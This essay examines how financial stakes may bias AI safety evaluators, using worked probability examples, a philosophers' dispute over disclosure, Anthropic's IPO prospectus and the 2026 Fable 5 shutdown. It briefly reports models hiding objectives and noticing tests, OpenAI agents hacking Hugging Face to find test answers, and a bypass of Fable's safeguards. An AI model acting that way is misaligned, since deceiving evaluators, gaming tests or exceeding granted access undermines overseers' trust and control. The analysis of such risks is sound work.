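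Some philosophers think the textbooks are too strict. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, David Hitchcock says that people who point out a bias are rarely trying to prove a claim false. He gives the example of a Canadian government scientist who claimed on a slide in a 2005 talk that people with much to lose backed most criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that he meant this as a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely, and the scientist agreed. Hitchcock thinks such a warning is legitimate, but that treating the bias as proof of a flawed argument would be a mistake.

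When first asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist in Hitchcock's example said the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. That is much stronger than a warning, and he accepted the milder reading only after Hitchcock offered it. People may go from "be careful" to "ignore them" more often than Hitchcock allows.

The philosopher Douglas Walton defined a fallacy as an argument that seems correct but is not (Hansen, 2024, *Notes to Fallacies*). He treated many everyday arguments as reasonable but provisional, and drew up critical questions for listeners to ask about each type. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the expert is trustworthy. On this approach, a safety researcher's shares in an AI firm are a reason to ask her more questions, which she may be able to answer.

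### The charge of McCarthyism

In *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kenneth Rothman (1993) compared rules about researchers' financial interests to the tactics of Joseph McCarthy, the American senator who ruined careers in the 1950s by accusing people of Communist ties. Rothman objected that such rules encourage readers to judge a study by its author's associations instead of its methods and data.

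An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2008) also drew the comparison, imitating McCarthy-era investigators by asking scientists whether they were now, or had ever been, recipients of company funds. The writer complained that a "yes" would probably keep even a distinguished scientist off government advisory boards. Thomas Stossel of Harvard Medical School called the concern about industry ties a witch hunt, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Conflicts and Interests*. He and a colleague argued that many cures had come from the links that critics called corrupting.

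The usual reply is that a rule about conflicts of interest doesn't accuse anyone. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, an answer to a later critic, cites Dennis Thompson, who wrote in the same year as Rothman that the rules don't assume most researchers let money influence them. This reply works well for rules that only require authors to declare their interests, since the study still appears and readers can judge it, but less well for rules that exclude people. McCarthy's targets lost their jobs, and a scientist whom a committee turns away because of her funding also loses something.

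Readers can't judge most studies on their merits alone, because they can't see everything the researchers did. Someone reading a drug trial doesn't know whether the authors dropped inconvenient patients or tried several statistical tests and reported the most favorable one. Medical journals seem to have found this persuasive. O'Connor and Callender (2026) report in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that several leading ones, including *JAMA*, tightened their conflict-of-interest rules in the early 2000s.

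### What readers can check and what they must trust

Most disagreements about an author's interest become easier once readers separate the claims they can check from those they must take on trust. If a mathematician with $10 million in Anthropic shares publishes a proof, the shares don't affect whether each step follows from the last. If she says that she tested a model last week and it seemed fine, the shares matter, because her word is the only evidence. An author's interest can also affect which evidence she publishes and which questions she asks, and both effects are hard to see in a finished paper.

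Others can check most of a published experiment if its code is open. If an AI firm reports that a model refuses to help build a weapon, and releases both the code and the model, anyone with the skill can rerun the test, and the authors' shares in the firm won't affect the new result.

But the authors' shares could have affected which result they published. Models answer partly at random, so the same test can come out differently each time. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If 100 safe models and 100 dangerous ones each took the test once, 90 safe models and 20 dangerous ones would pass, so 82% of the models that passed would be safe. If the authors instead tested each model five times and published only its best run, nearly all the safe models and about 67 of the dangerous ones would have a published pass, and only about 60% of those models would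 be safe.

A reader who reruns the test gets the same 82% without relying on the authors' report, but she won't learn about other tests they ran and left out, or never thought of running.

A company's risk report is harder to check. Readers of Anthropic's report can judge whether the company's claim that known misalignment will probably do little harm follows from the published evidence, and they can test the models it has released. They have to take Anthropic's word for what is in the redacted passages and for the results of tests on unreleased models. Outside reviewers who see nearly everything can help, but general readers still have to take the word of those reviewers, even though the reviewers don't own shares in the company.

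### How much a verdict of "safe" is worth

Invented numbers can show how a financial stake affects testimony. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and has no way to check. A disinterested evaluator calls safe models safe 90% of the time and unsafe models safe 20% of the time. For an evaluator whose shares gain value when models are judged safe, those rates are 98% and 60%.

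Suppose a disinterested evaluator and a shareholder each examine 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. The disinterested evaluator approves 90 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones. Since 90 of her 110 approvals are correct, her approval should raise the reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 82%. The shareholder approves 98 safe models and 60 unsafe ones, so 98 of her 158 approvals are correct, and her approval should raise the reader's confidence only to 62%.

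A warning, by contrast, is more convincing from a shareholder. The disinterested evaluator flags 80 unsafe models and 10 safe ones, so a model she flags is 89% likely to be unsafe. The shareholder flags only 40 unsafe models and 2 safe ones, so a model she flags is 95% likely to be unsafe. The case for letting evaluators hold shares is right on this point, because a warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it would rather not. But the shareholder flags half as many of the unsafe models, so a company that wants to catch them should prefer the disinterested evaluator.

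These results depend on the stake rewarding reassurance. If it rewards alarm instead, as the critics of Anthropic believe, the evaluator will call some safe models dangerous and almost no dangerous models safe. Suppose she says "safe" 40% of the time when a model is safe and 2% of the time when it isn't. For a reader who starts at 50%, "safe" is then the surprising verdict and raises confidence that the model is safe to 95%, while a warning raises the probability that it is dangerous to only 62%.

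| Evaluator | Says "safe" of a safe model | Says "safe" of an unsafe model | Chance it is safe after "safe" | Chance it is unsafe after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |
| Stake rewards reassurance | 98% | 60% | 62% | 95% |
| Stake rewards alarm | 40% | 2% | 95% | 62% |
| Has a stake, direction unknown | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| No stake, little access | 60% | 50% | 55% | 56% |

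The fourth row is for a reader who knows that the evaluator has a stake but thinks the stake is equally likely to reward reassurance or alarm. She should give either verdict less weight than she would give a disinterested evaluator's, though both still count as evidence.

The last row shows an outsider who has no financial stake and has hardly seen the model. Her verdict of "safe" raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 55%, less than the shareholder's verdict does. So a reader who listened only to disinterested people could end up worse informed than one who listened to an insider and allowed for her shares. This lends some support to Carlsmith's argument that work inside the companies is valuable, though an insider without shares would be better.

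Agreement among insiders may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If five shareholders with the error rates above reached their verdicts independently and all said "safe", the reader could be 92% confident. If the same pressures led all five to the same mistakes, she should be barely more than 62% confident, the figure for a single shareholder.

Nobody knows the real error rates of evaluators at AI companies, so the ones used here are only illustrative. The result also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who was already 90% sure that a model was safe would put the chance of danger at 2% if the disinterested evaluator called it safe, and at 6% if the shareholder did. Both figures sound reassuring, but the second risk is nearly three times the first.

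### An expert's probability of catastrophe

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10%, and Marcus Williams puts it at 70%. No one can test these estimates with repeated trials, and neither man has a record of forecasting past catastrophes that would show how accurate he is. A reader can examine whatever reasons they give, such as how well current methods control models, but getting from those reasons to a number is mostly judgment, so she is taking most of that step on trust.

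Both men work for companies that pay staff partly in shares. If bad safety news lowers the value of those shares, their estimates deserve extra weight, like the shareholder's warning in the example, but if bad news works as advertising, they deserve less. A reader who doesn't know which is true should move some way toward the experts' view, but not as far as she would for equally well-informed people with no stake. Money may not be the main source of bias, either. Drake Thomas thought his friends and his prestigious job biased him more than his shares did.

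People can have an interest in raising alarm about AI without owning shares. The Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks, helps fund the Tarbell fellowship, which supports journalists who cover AI. According to Talking Biz News, when one news organization published a Tarbell-supported story that mentioned the institute, OpenAI's representatives pointed out the connection and the outlet quietly added a disclosure. The connection is not evidence for or against the facts in the story, but it is more relevant to which facts the story included and why the reporter was covering that subject.

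### The philosophers' dispute

In July 2026, academic philosophers began arguing in public about financial stakes in AI firms and the independence of research. Philosophy is a good test of the view that only arguments matter, not their authors' interests, because philosophers publish few experiments and readers can usually follow the whole argument on the page.

AI companies have been hiring philosophers and paying others as consultants. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists four at Anthropic, including Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind. A July update added that a fifth was joining Anthropic. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does some consulting, replied that he gives models moral dilemmas, questions them about weak points in their answers, and reports on their reasoning.

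Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, wrote an open letter calling on philosophy journals to make authors declare their ties to industry. The declarations would cover unpaid ties, such as special access to data or models, according to extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026). More than 200 people, including the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, signed within about a week, according to 许 (2026), in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*.

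O'Connor and Callender, who have studied how tobacco companies influenced science, say a company can do this without corrupting anyone, by funding honest research that happens to suit it. A soda company can fund work on how exercise affects health, and a social media company can fund work on how users spread misinformation, which draws attention away from what the platform does. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had already compared technology companies' funding of AI ethics with the tobacco industry's methods.

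Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, is the letter's most prominent critic, although he supports its main proposal. He thinks industry money can influence what a philosopher writes, even though an Anthropic grant can't make a sound argument about AI unsound. A philosopher with industry money might discuss weak objections at length and dismiss a strong one in two sentences, or never take up a question that would embarrass the funder. Readers can't see those choices any better than they can see a scientist's discarded data.

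Kumar allows that the literature as a whole could be skewed even if every funded paper is sound. For example, AI companies could pay for work arguing that a world without jobs can still be meaningful, and leave less comfortable work unfunded. He notes that they already fund research on the danger of human extinction from AI, perhaps because it makes the technology look powerful.

Kumar disagrees with the letter about which way the field leans. Most philosophy about AI is critical of it, he says, because journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems. He adds that professors have their own reasons to dislike a technology that writes their students' essays and may lower their status. He thinks these pressures are much stronger than the influence of industry money, so a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature slightly more balanced. Kumar has not taken money from any AI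 company, but his essay discloses support from the John Templeton Foundation, which O'Connor and Callender had listed among philosophy's private funders.

Callender answered that even a small amount of biased work can do great harm. Public and non-profit sources provided most of the money for the research linking smoking to lung cancer, but the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. A handful of scientists did much to spread doubt about climate change, and industry-funded reports appeared in testimony to Congress and in the press.

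Both could be right about different readers. A philosopher who reads one industry-friendly paper has dozens of critical ones to compare it with, but a legislator may hear from only one expert. The tobacco comparison also assumes that the honest answer is already known. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, but philosophers still disagree about whether AI does more harm than good. An unpopular paper in favor of AI may therefore just be dissent.

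Kumar also worries about what follows disclosure. He asks why the letter's signers would stop at a line in the endnotes if many of them think AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to declaring this work but wanted to know whether journals would eventually refuse to review papers like his. Callender told him the signers were asking only for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is sometimes justified, as with tobacco. Rothman's comparison with McCarthyism would fit a ban on such papers much better than a declaration.

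Kumar's broader claim is that ideology has captured much more of academic life than industry has. A report published in October offers little support for this. Weinberg (2026) writes in *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy* that Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, who wrote the report for a commission on the state of the humanities, found philosophy "generally healthy" in the respects that concerned them. The commission was looking for scholarship that serves political goals. A field could pass that test and still reward its members for criticizing AI, which is closer to what Kumar describes. Fine and Rosen are also philosophers assessing their own profession, so they have an interest too.

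Oisín Keohane, who teaches philosophy at the University of Dundee, defends working with AI companies. In *Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher* (Humphreys, 2026), he says that if philosophers stay away, the companies' moral choices are left "less examined". He is also campaigning to save Dundee's philosophy program, and the industry's interest in philosophers helps that campaign. That doesn't count against his argument, which readers can judge for themselves. He also concedes that OpenAI gave skeptics their best evidence yet when its head of ethics left and it did not refill the post. A philosopher inside a company can examine its choices only while it employs her, and outsiders have to take her word for how much difference she made.

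Funding continued after the letter. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that in October the London School of Economics announced a $5.3 million donation from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, for a new group of philosophers. They will work mainly on the largest challenges posed by AI that could transform the world, and also on how to weigh the interests of people, animals and perhaps artificial beings. Other philosophers will be able to check each step of the group's arguments, but not what its members would have studied with a different funder.

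## Does a safety finding raise or lower a firm's value?

A reader can correct for the bias an evaluator's shares may create only if she knows its direction, which depends partly on what the evaluator finds. News that a model is dangerously good at hacking may attract customers, as the critics say, but news that it deceives its users or can easily be tricked into ignoring its safeguards gives customers a reason to buy something else.

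### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, became public on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 list things that could hurt shareholders, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 such pages.

The length of the risk section means less than it seems to. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors find it harder to sue over something the company warned them about, so lawyers would rather include too much than too little.

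According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also said that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Because some models have become better at hiding their objectives, Anthropic may become worse at measuring how well they behave.

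An earlier draft included a similar admission, that models may notice when someone is testing them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that few if any companies had ever told investors their technology might cause human extinction.

An article on the website The State of AI argues that Anthropic could warn about extinction for years at little risk to itself, because the warnings set it apart from its rivals. Warnings in a prospectus are harder to dismiss as advertising, because the company is legally liable for what it tells potential investors. But a company faces greater legal penalties for leaving out a risk than for overstating one, so these warnings may show only that Anthropic's lawyers were careful.

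Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks it understates how much the company would give up for safety, because Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's executives probably thought that talk of danger would put investors off, which is evidence against the view that alarm raises a firm's value. Reporters found the document strikingly alarming compared with other companies' filings. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own staff say elsewhere, so both reactions make sense.

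In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) makes a different complaint, that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The omission is partly by design, since a prospectus is supposed to tell investors what could happen to their money, and Anthropic's describes extinction as a hazard to the business.

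### How a finding can cost a company money

A safety finding costs a firm most directly when it delays a release. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown.

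Anthropic has to pay for computing power whether or not a model ships. On 10 November it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day, falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If a model were delayed, older models could still use some of that computing power, but Anthropic would have to cover the bills without revenue from the new one.

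Investors may also react to how a delay looks. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had made the right decision.

Governments can impose larger costs. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

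*Anthropic's IPO*, an article on Webull's investment site, reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the Pentagon's action could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was keeping a commitment, not reporting a test result, but the case shows that caution can be expensive.

A company can also suffer for a rival's mistakes. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test. An Anthropic shareholder might expect such news to send worried OpenAI customers to Anthropic, or to lead to regulation that affects both companies.

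The last cost is liability. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, which limits how much such a risk matters to them.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value. So even if investors were perfectly informed, the share price would reflect at most a tenth of the expected harm. Mowshowitz makes the point more bluntly, saying that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

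### How a finding can make a company money

Critics who see warnings about AI as advertising call them "doom marketing". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the charge in June, when Anthropic, days after filing confidentially for its IPO, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

Amodei has suggested that safety also helps sell models. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Nolan also attributes Anthropic's popularity with business customers partly to its focus on safety.

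A company earns this kind of trust by looking for problems and fixing them. Publishing a flaw along with its fix can make the company look honest, while a flaw it cannot fix reduces trust. A safety researcher who owns shares therefore has little reason to hide small, fixable failures but more reason to hesitate over reporting a large one. Customers may also care about only some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, but it may not care whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

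Anthropic seems unsure how much its safety work adds to profits. It told investors in its prospectus that it believes building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". It also said that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, that the work uses a lot of resources, and that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety, though it had said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. If executives had strong evidence that safety raised profits, they would probably have included it in the prospectus.

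Rules can also favor established companies, as Sacks argues. How far that raises Anthropic's value depends on which rules Congress passes, if any.

### Claude Mythos, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

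Selected organizations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them and says Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, but in return some of the world's largest technology companies tried a product that nobody else could buy, and the model's power made headlines. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May. This is the best case for the view that alarm raises a firm's value. However, Nolan attributes much of the growth in customers to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and investors might have paid the same price without the restriction.

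The sacrifice was also temporary. On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, for everyone else. In the month before, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The finding about hacking didn't stop Anthropic from selling a powerful model, but it made the sale depend on the safeguards, so a finding that they didn't work would now cost the company much more.

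### The June shutdown

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to raise his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. The next afternoon the government banned foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

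The flaw seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could check part of it because some of those models were on sale. Anthropic also says government researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

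The reaction was out of proportion to the flaw, partly because of politics. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the report and had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity. They had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to deal with the problem.

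The shutdown directly cost Anthropic at most about $2.3 billion in revenue, or 0.24% of its $965 billion valuation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, so it earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. The upper limit is based on Anthropic earning nothing for the 18 full days that Fable was offline. The real loss was surely much smaller, because its other models kept working and Fable was only three days old.

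A larger effect would have to come from what investors expected to happen next. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) thought that open hostility with the administration and the risk that the government might switch the models off again could each obstruct the IPO. The repairs also made the product slightly worse. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming requests.

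Jassy, who raised the alarm, represented one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. By Nolan's estimate, Amazon's stake was worth between $135 billion and $160 billion that month, so a 1% fall would have cost it around $1.5 billion. His call is some evidence that owning shares doesn't keep people quiet. But Amazon also had reasons to speak up, because it sells Claude to its own customers, would be blamed if they came to harm, and competes with Anthropic with its own models. Jassy also didn't risk his job by calling, as a junior tester might.

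Anthropic gained something too. It agreed to give officials earlier access to important models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on an industry standard for judging bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The June flaw would score low on added capability, since weaker models could do the same things.

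If governments adopt a scale like this, minor findings should cost companies less, and testers should have less to fear from reporting them. The companies would also have helped decide which findings count as minor.

Government caution was costly for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A restriction on both companies hurts their sales but gives customers less reason to switch between them.

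### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In November Anthropic made a statement that is very hard to classify as good or bad news. It concerned the threshold in its scaling policy for compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling of pace, and if AI doing research, rather than, say, more staff, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

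*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

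The same amendment set the price range for the shares at $70 to $78, so prospective buyers learned what the shares might cost at the same time as they learned that the company's research was speeding up, perhaps beyond its control. Anthropic warned that it could lose sight of some of its own processes. But Mowshowitz says the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to fall behind its rivals if this fails. If he is right, reaching the safety threshold would also be a business milestone.

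杨 (2026) made a similar point about the 2 November version in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. 杨 wrote that the disclosure supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and also showed investors that new safety limits might slow its business. Anthropic had said it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human supervision, even if that became possible.

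Anthropic's statement appeared in its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. That would be an odd way to seek publicity, though critics who think firms profit from alarm will notice the timing. The statement was most likely included because a company that sells shares has to tell buyers important facts before they buy. That requirement doesn't establish whether the statement was accurate.

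Outsiders can't easily judge that, because the statement rests on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. METR, which reviewed internal data, had to leave much of its evidence out of its report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the omitted details were commercially sensitive and would also help others go faster, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be sincere, but the first shows that evidence about a danger can be valuable to competitors, so a company can have a business reason to hide it even when the danger itself is good advertising.

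Meeting the threshold didn't force Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for more security research and model behavior testing, and for records of important development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. These measures cost money and may slow the company somewhat. An executive with shares had a reason to declare the threshold met, because that suggests growth, and a reason to wait, because it brings extra work and scrutiny. Nobody outside the company can tell which reason was stronger, or whether either affected the decision.

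### Payments that depend on milestones

Some investors attach conditions to their funding, so a judgment about a model could trigger a payment. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic. It paid $10 billion immediately, and the other $30 billion depends on milestones.

Nolan's report doesn't specify the milestones, and the incentive depends on what they are. If Anthropic has to meet a sales target, a finding that delays a model puts the money at risk. If it has to build a model with certain abilities, a finding that the model has dangerous new skills might even help. The $30 billion is about a fifth of everything Anthropic had raised by the end of June, so it could have mattered a lot in the spring. It matters less now, since the IPO and the private share sale together raised more than $100 billion. Anthropic would also have to give Google something in return, presumably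 shares, so missing a milestone would cost it less than $30 billion.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once gave a technical judgment even larger consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The board therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

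In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. They changed the terms again in April 2026, so that the payments are capped and run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. This removed most of the financial reason to call a model AGI or to avoid calling it that.

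### What prices can and cannot show

Anthropic's available prices are too far apart or too erratic to settle the argument by looking at how the price changed after each piece of safety news. The table shows the nearest prices on either side of each event.

| Event | Price before | Price after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos restricted, 7 April | $380 billion valuation (February) | $965 billion valuation (May) | Sales grew very fast, and investors put in $65 billion |
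| Models offline, 12 June to 1 July | $58.90 a share (May) | $83 a share (November) | Nearly six months of growth |
| Threshold statement, 10 November | Range of $70 to $78, set the same day | $83 a share at the IPO | Investors' demand for the whole offering |
| Pause in new releases, reported 30 November | $73.85 to $115.10 in the first seven sessions | $126 on 4 December | Few shares trade freely, and a Nasdaq 100 listing is coming |

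Every price went up, including after the pause, which is the most interesting case because investors could react to it within hours. At face value, this contradicts the idea that safety news badly damages Anthropic, but the rises may have other causes. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 will soon have to buy the shares, so other investors may have bought early. New listings are also volatile without any safety news. SpaceX went public at $135 a share, rose above $211 within four days and fell below its offering price by late July, according to Webull.

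Economists usually handle this problem with an event study. They take a share's price change on the day of the news, subtract the change they would have expected from the wider market's movement, and check whether the remainder is larger than the share's normal daily swings. If Anthropic's shares normally moved about 5% a day and a typical piece of bad safety news lowered them by 2%, researchers would need about 25 similar pieces of news to distinguish the effect from chance. By 4 December the shares had traded for only 11 days.

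The share prices of companies that invest in Anthropic also reveal little about how a safety finding affects its value. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would lower Alphabet's share price by only about 0.4%, well within an ordinary day's movement.

The only measured reaction Mowshowitz reports is to sales. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that the company's value had fallen by about 4%. He thinks investors already knew it had been through a difficult period, and mentions stronger competition, unpopular models and problems with data retention.

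The data retention problem came from a safety measure. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admitted in June that this causes real problems with customers. The measure may therefore have contributed a little to the weak quarter, and so to the fall in value, but his account doesn't separate its effect from that of the other problems.

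Without good price data, the most reasonable guess is that the effect depends on the kind of finding. Researchers who measure what a model can do probably have the least to lose from reporting a danger, provided the company can still sell a restricted version. The pause commitment that Karnofsky blamed for the pressure to understate capabilities is also no longer in place.

People who test safeguards are in a worse position, because the plan for selling a dangerous model depends on their approval, and in June a small failure took one off the market. The same is probably true of researchers who find that a model deceives its makers, since nobody has a dependable fix. For their work, the fear of false reassurance seems more justified than that of false alarm. Executives who warn about AI in general are harder to classify, because their warnings also hurt rivals, and the company that gives them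 may get most of the credit.

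## Does money change what researchers find?

Researchers whose findings could cost their employer money don't necessarily reach different findings, but other fields have measured how often they do. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing company-funded medical research with research funded in other ways, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. None of the work below compares AI safety researchers who own shares with those who don't, so its value here depends on how similar their situation is to the ones studied.

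### Reviews of second-hand smoke

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether other people's cigarette smoke harms health. Review articles sum up existing studies, so their authors were mostly interpreting the same kind of evidence. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who had written it or what hypothesis Barnes and Bero were testing.

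Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry, meaning they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored, had written 29 of them. Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. Only a tie to the industry still predicted a conclusion of "harmless", with an odds ratio of 88.4.

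An odds ratio can look larger than a comparison of percentages because it compares odds. If one in eight reviews by unaffiliated authors had called passive smoking harmless (odds of 1 to 7), an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 93% of reviews by affiliated authors did (odds of nearly 13 to 1). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower bound would mean about 70%.

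It isn't clear from these figures whether the money changed anyone's mind or the industry found people who already doubted the danger. In at least one case, a company did change a conclusion. Philip Morris executives commissioned consultants to write review articles, and encouraged one author to revise his view that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death syndrome. His final article described the smoke's role as "less well established", according to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*. He disclosed the industry's funding, but readers couldn't tell from the disclosure how much the company had shaped the text.

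The tobacco industry's influence on research is probably near the upper limit of what money can do. The industry's future depended on one question, and companies had decades to organize their response. AI companies face many separate questions, and some safety findings may help them.

### Drug trials

The largest summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Bero and three others for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies. The review drew on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

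Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to have results favoring the sponsor's product. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to have favorable overall conclusions, and those conclusions were less likely to agree with the results. An AI company's risk report also contains test results and an overall verdict, and its authors have more freedom in wording the verdict.

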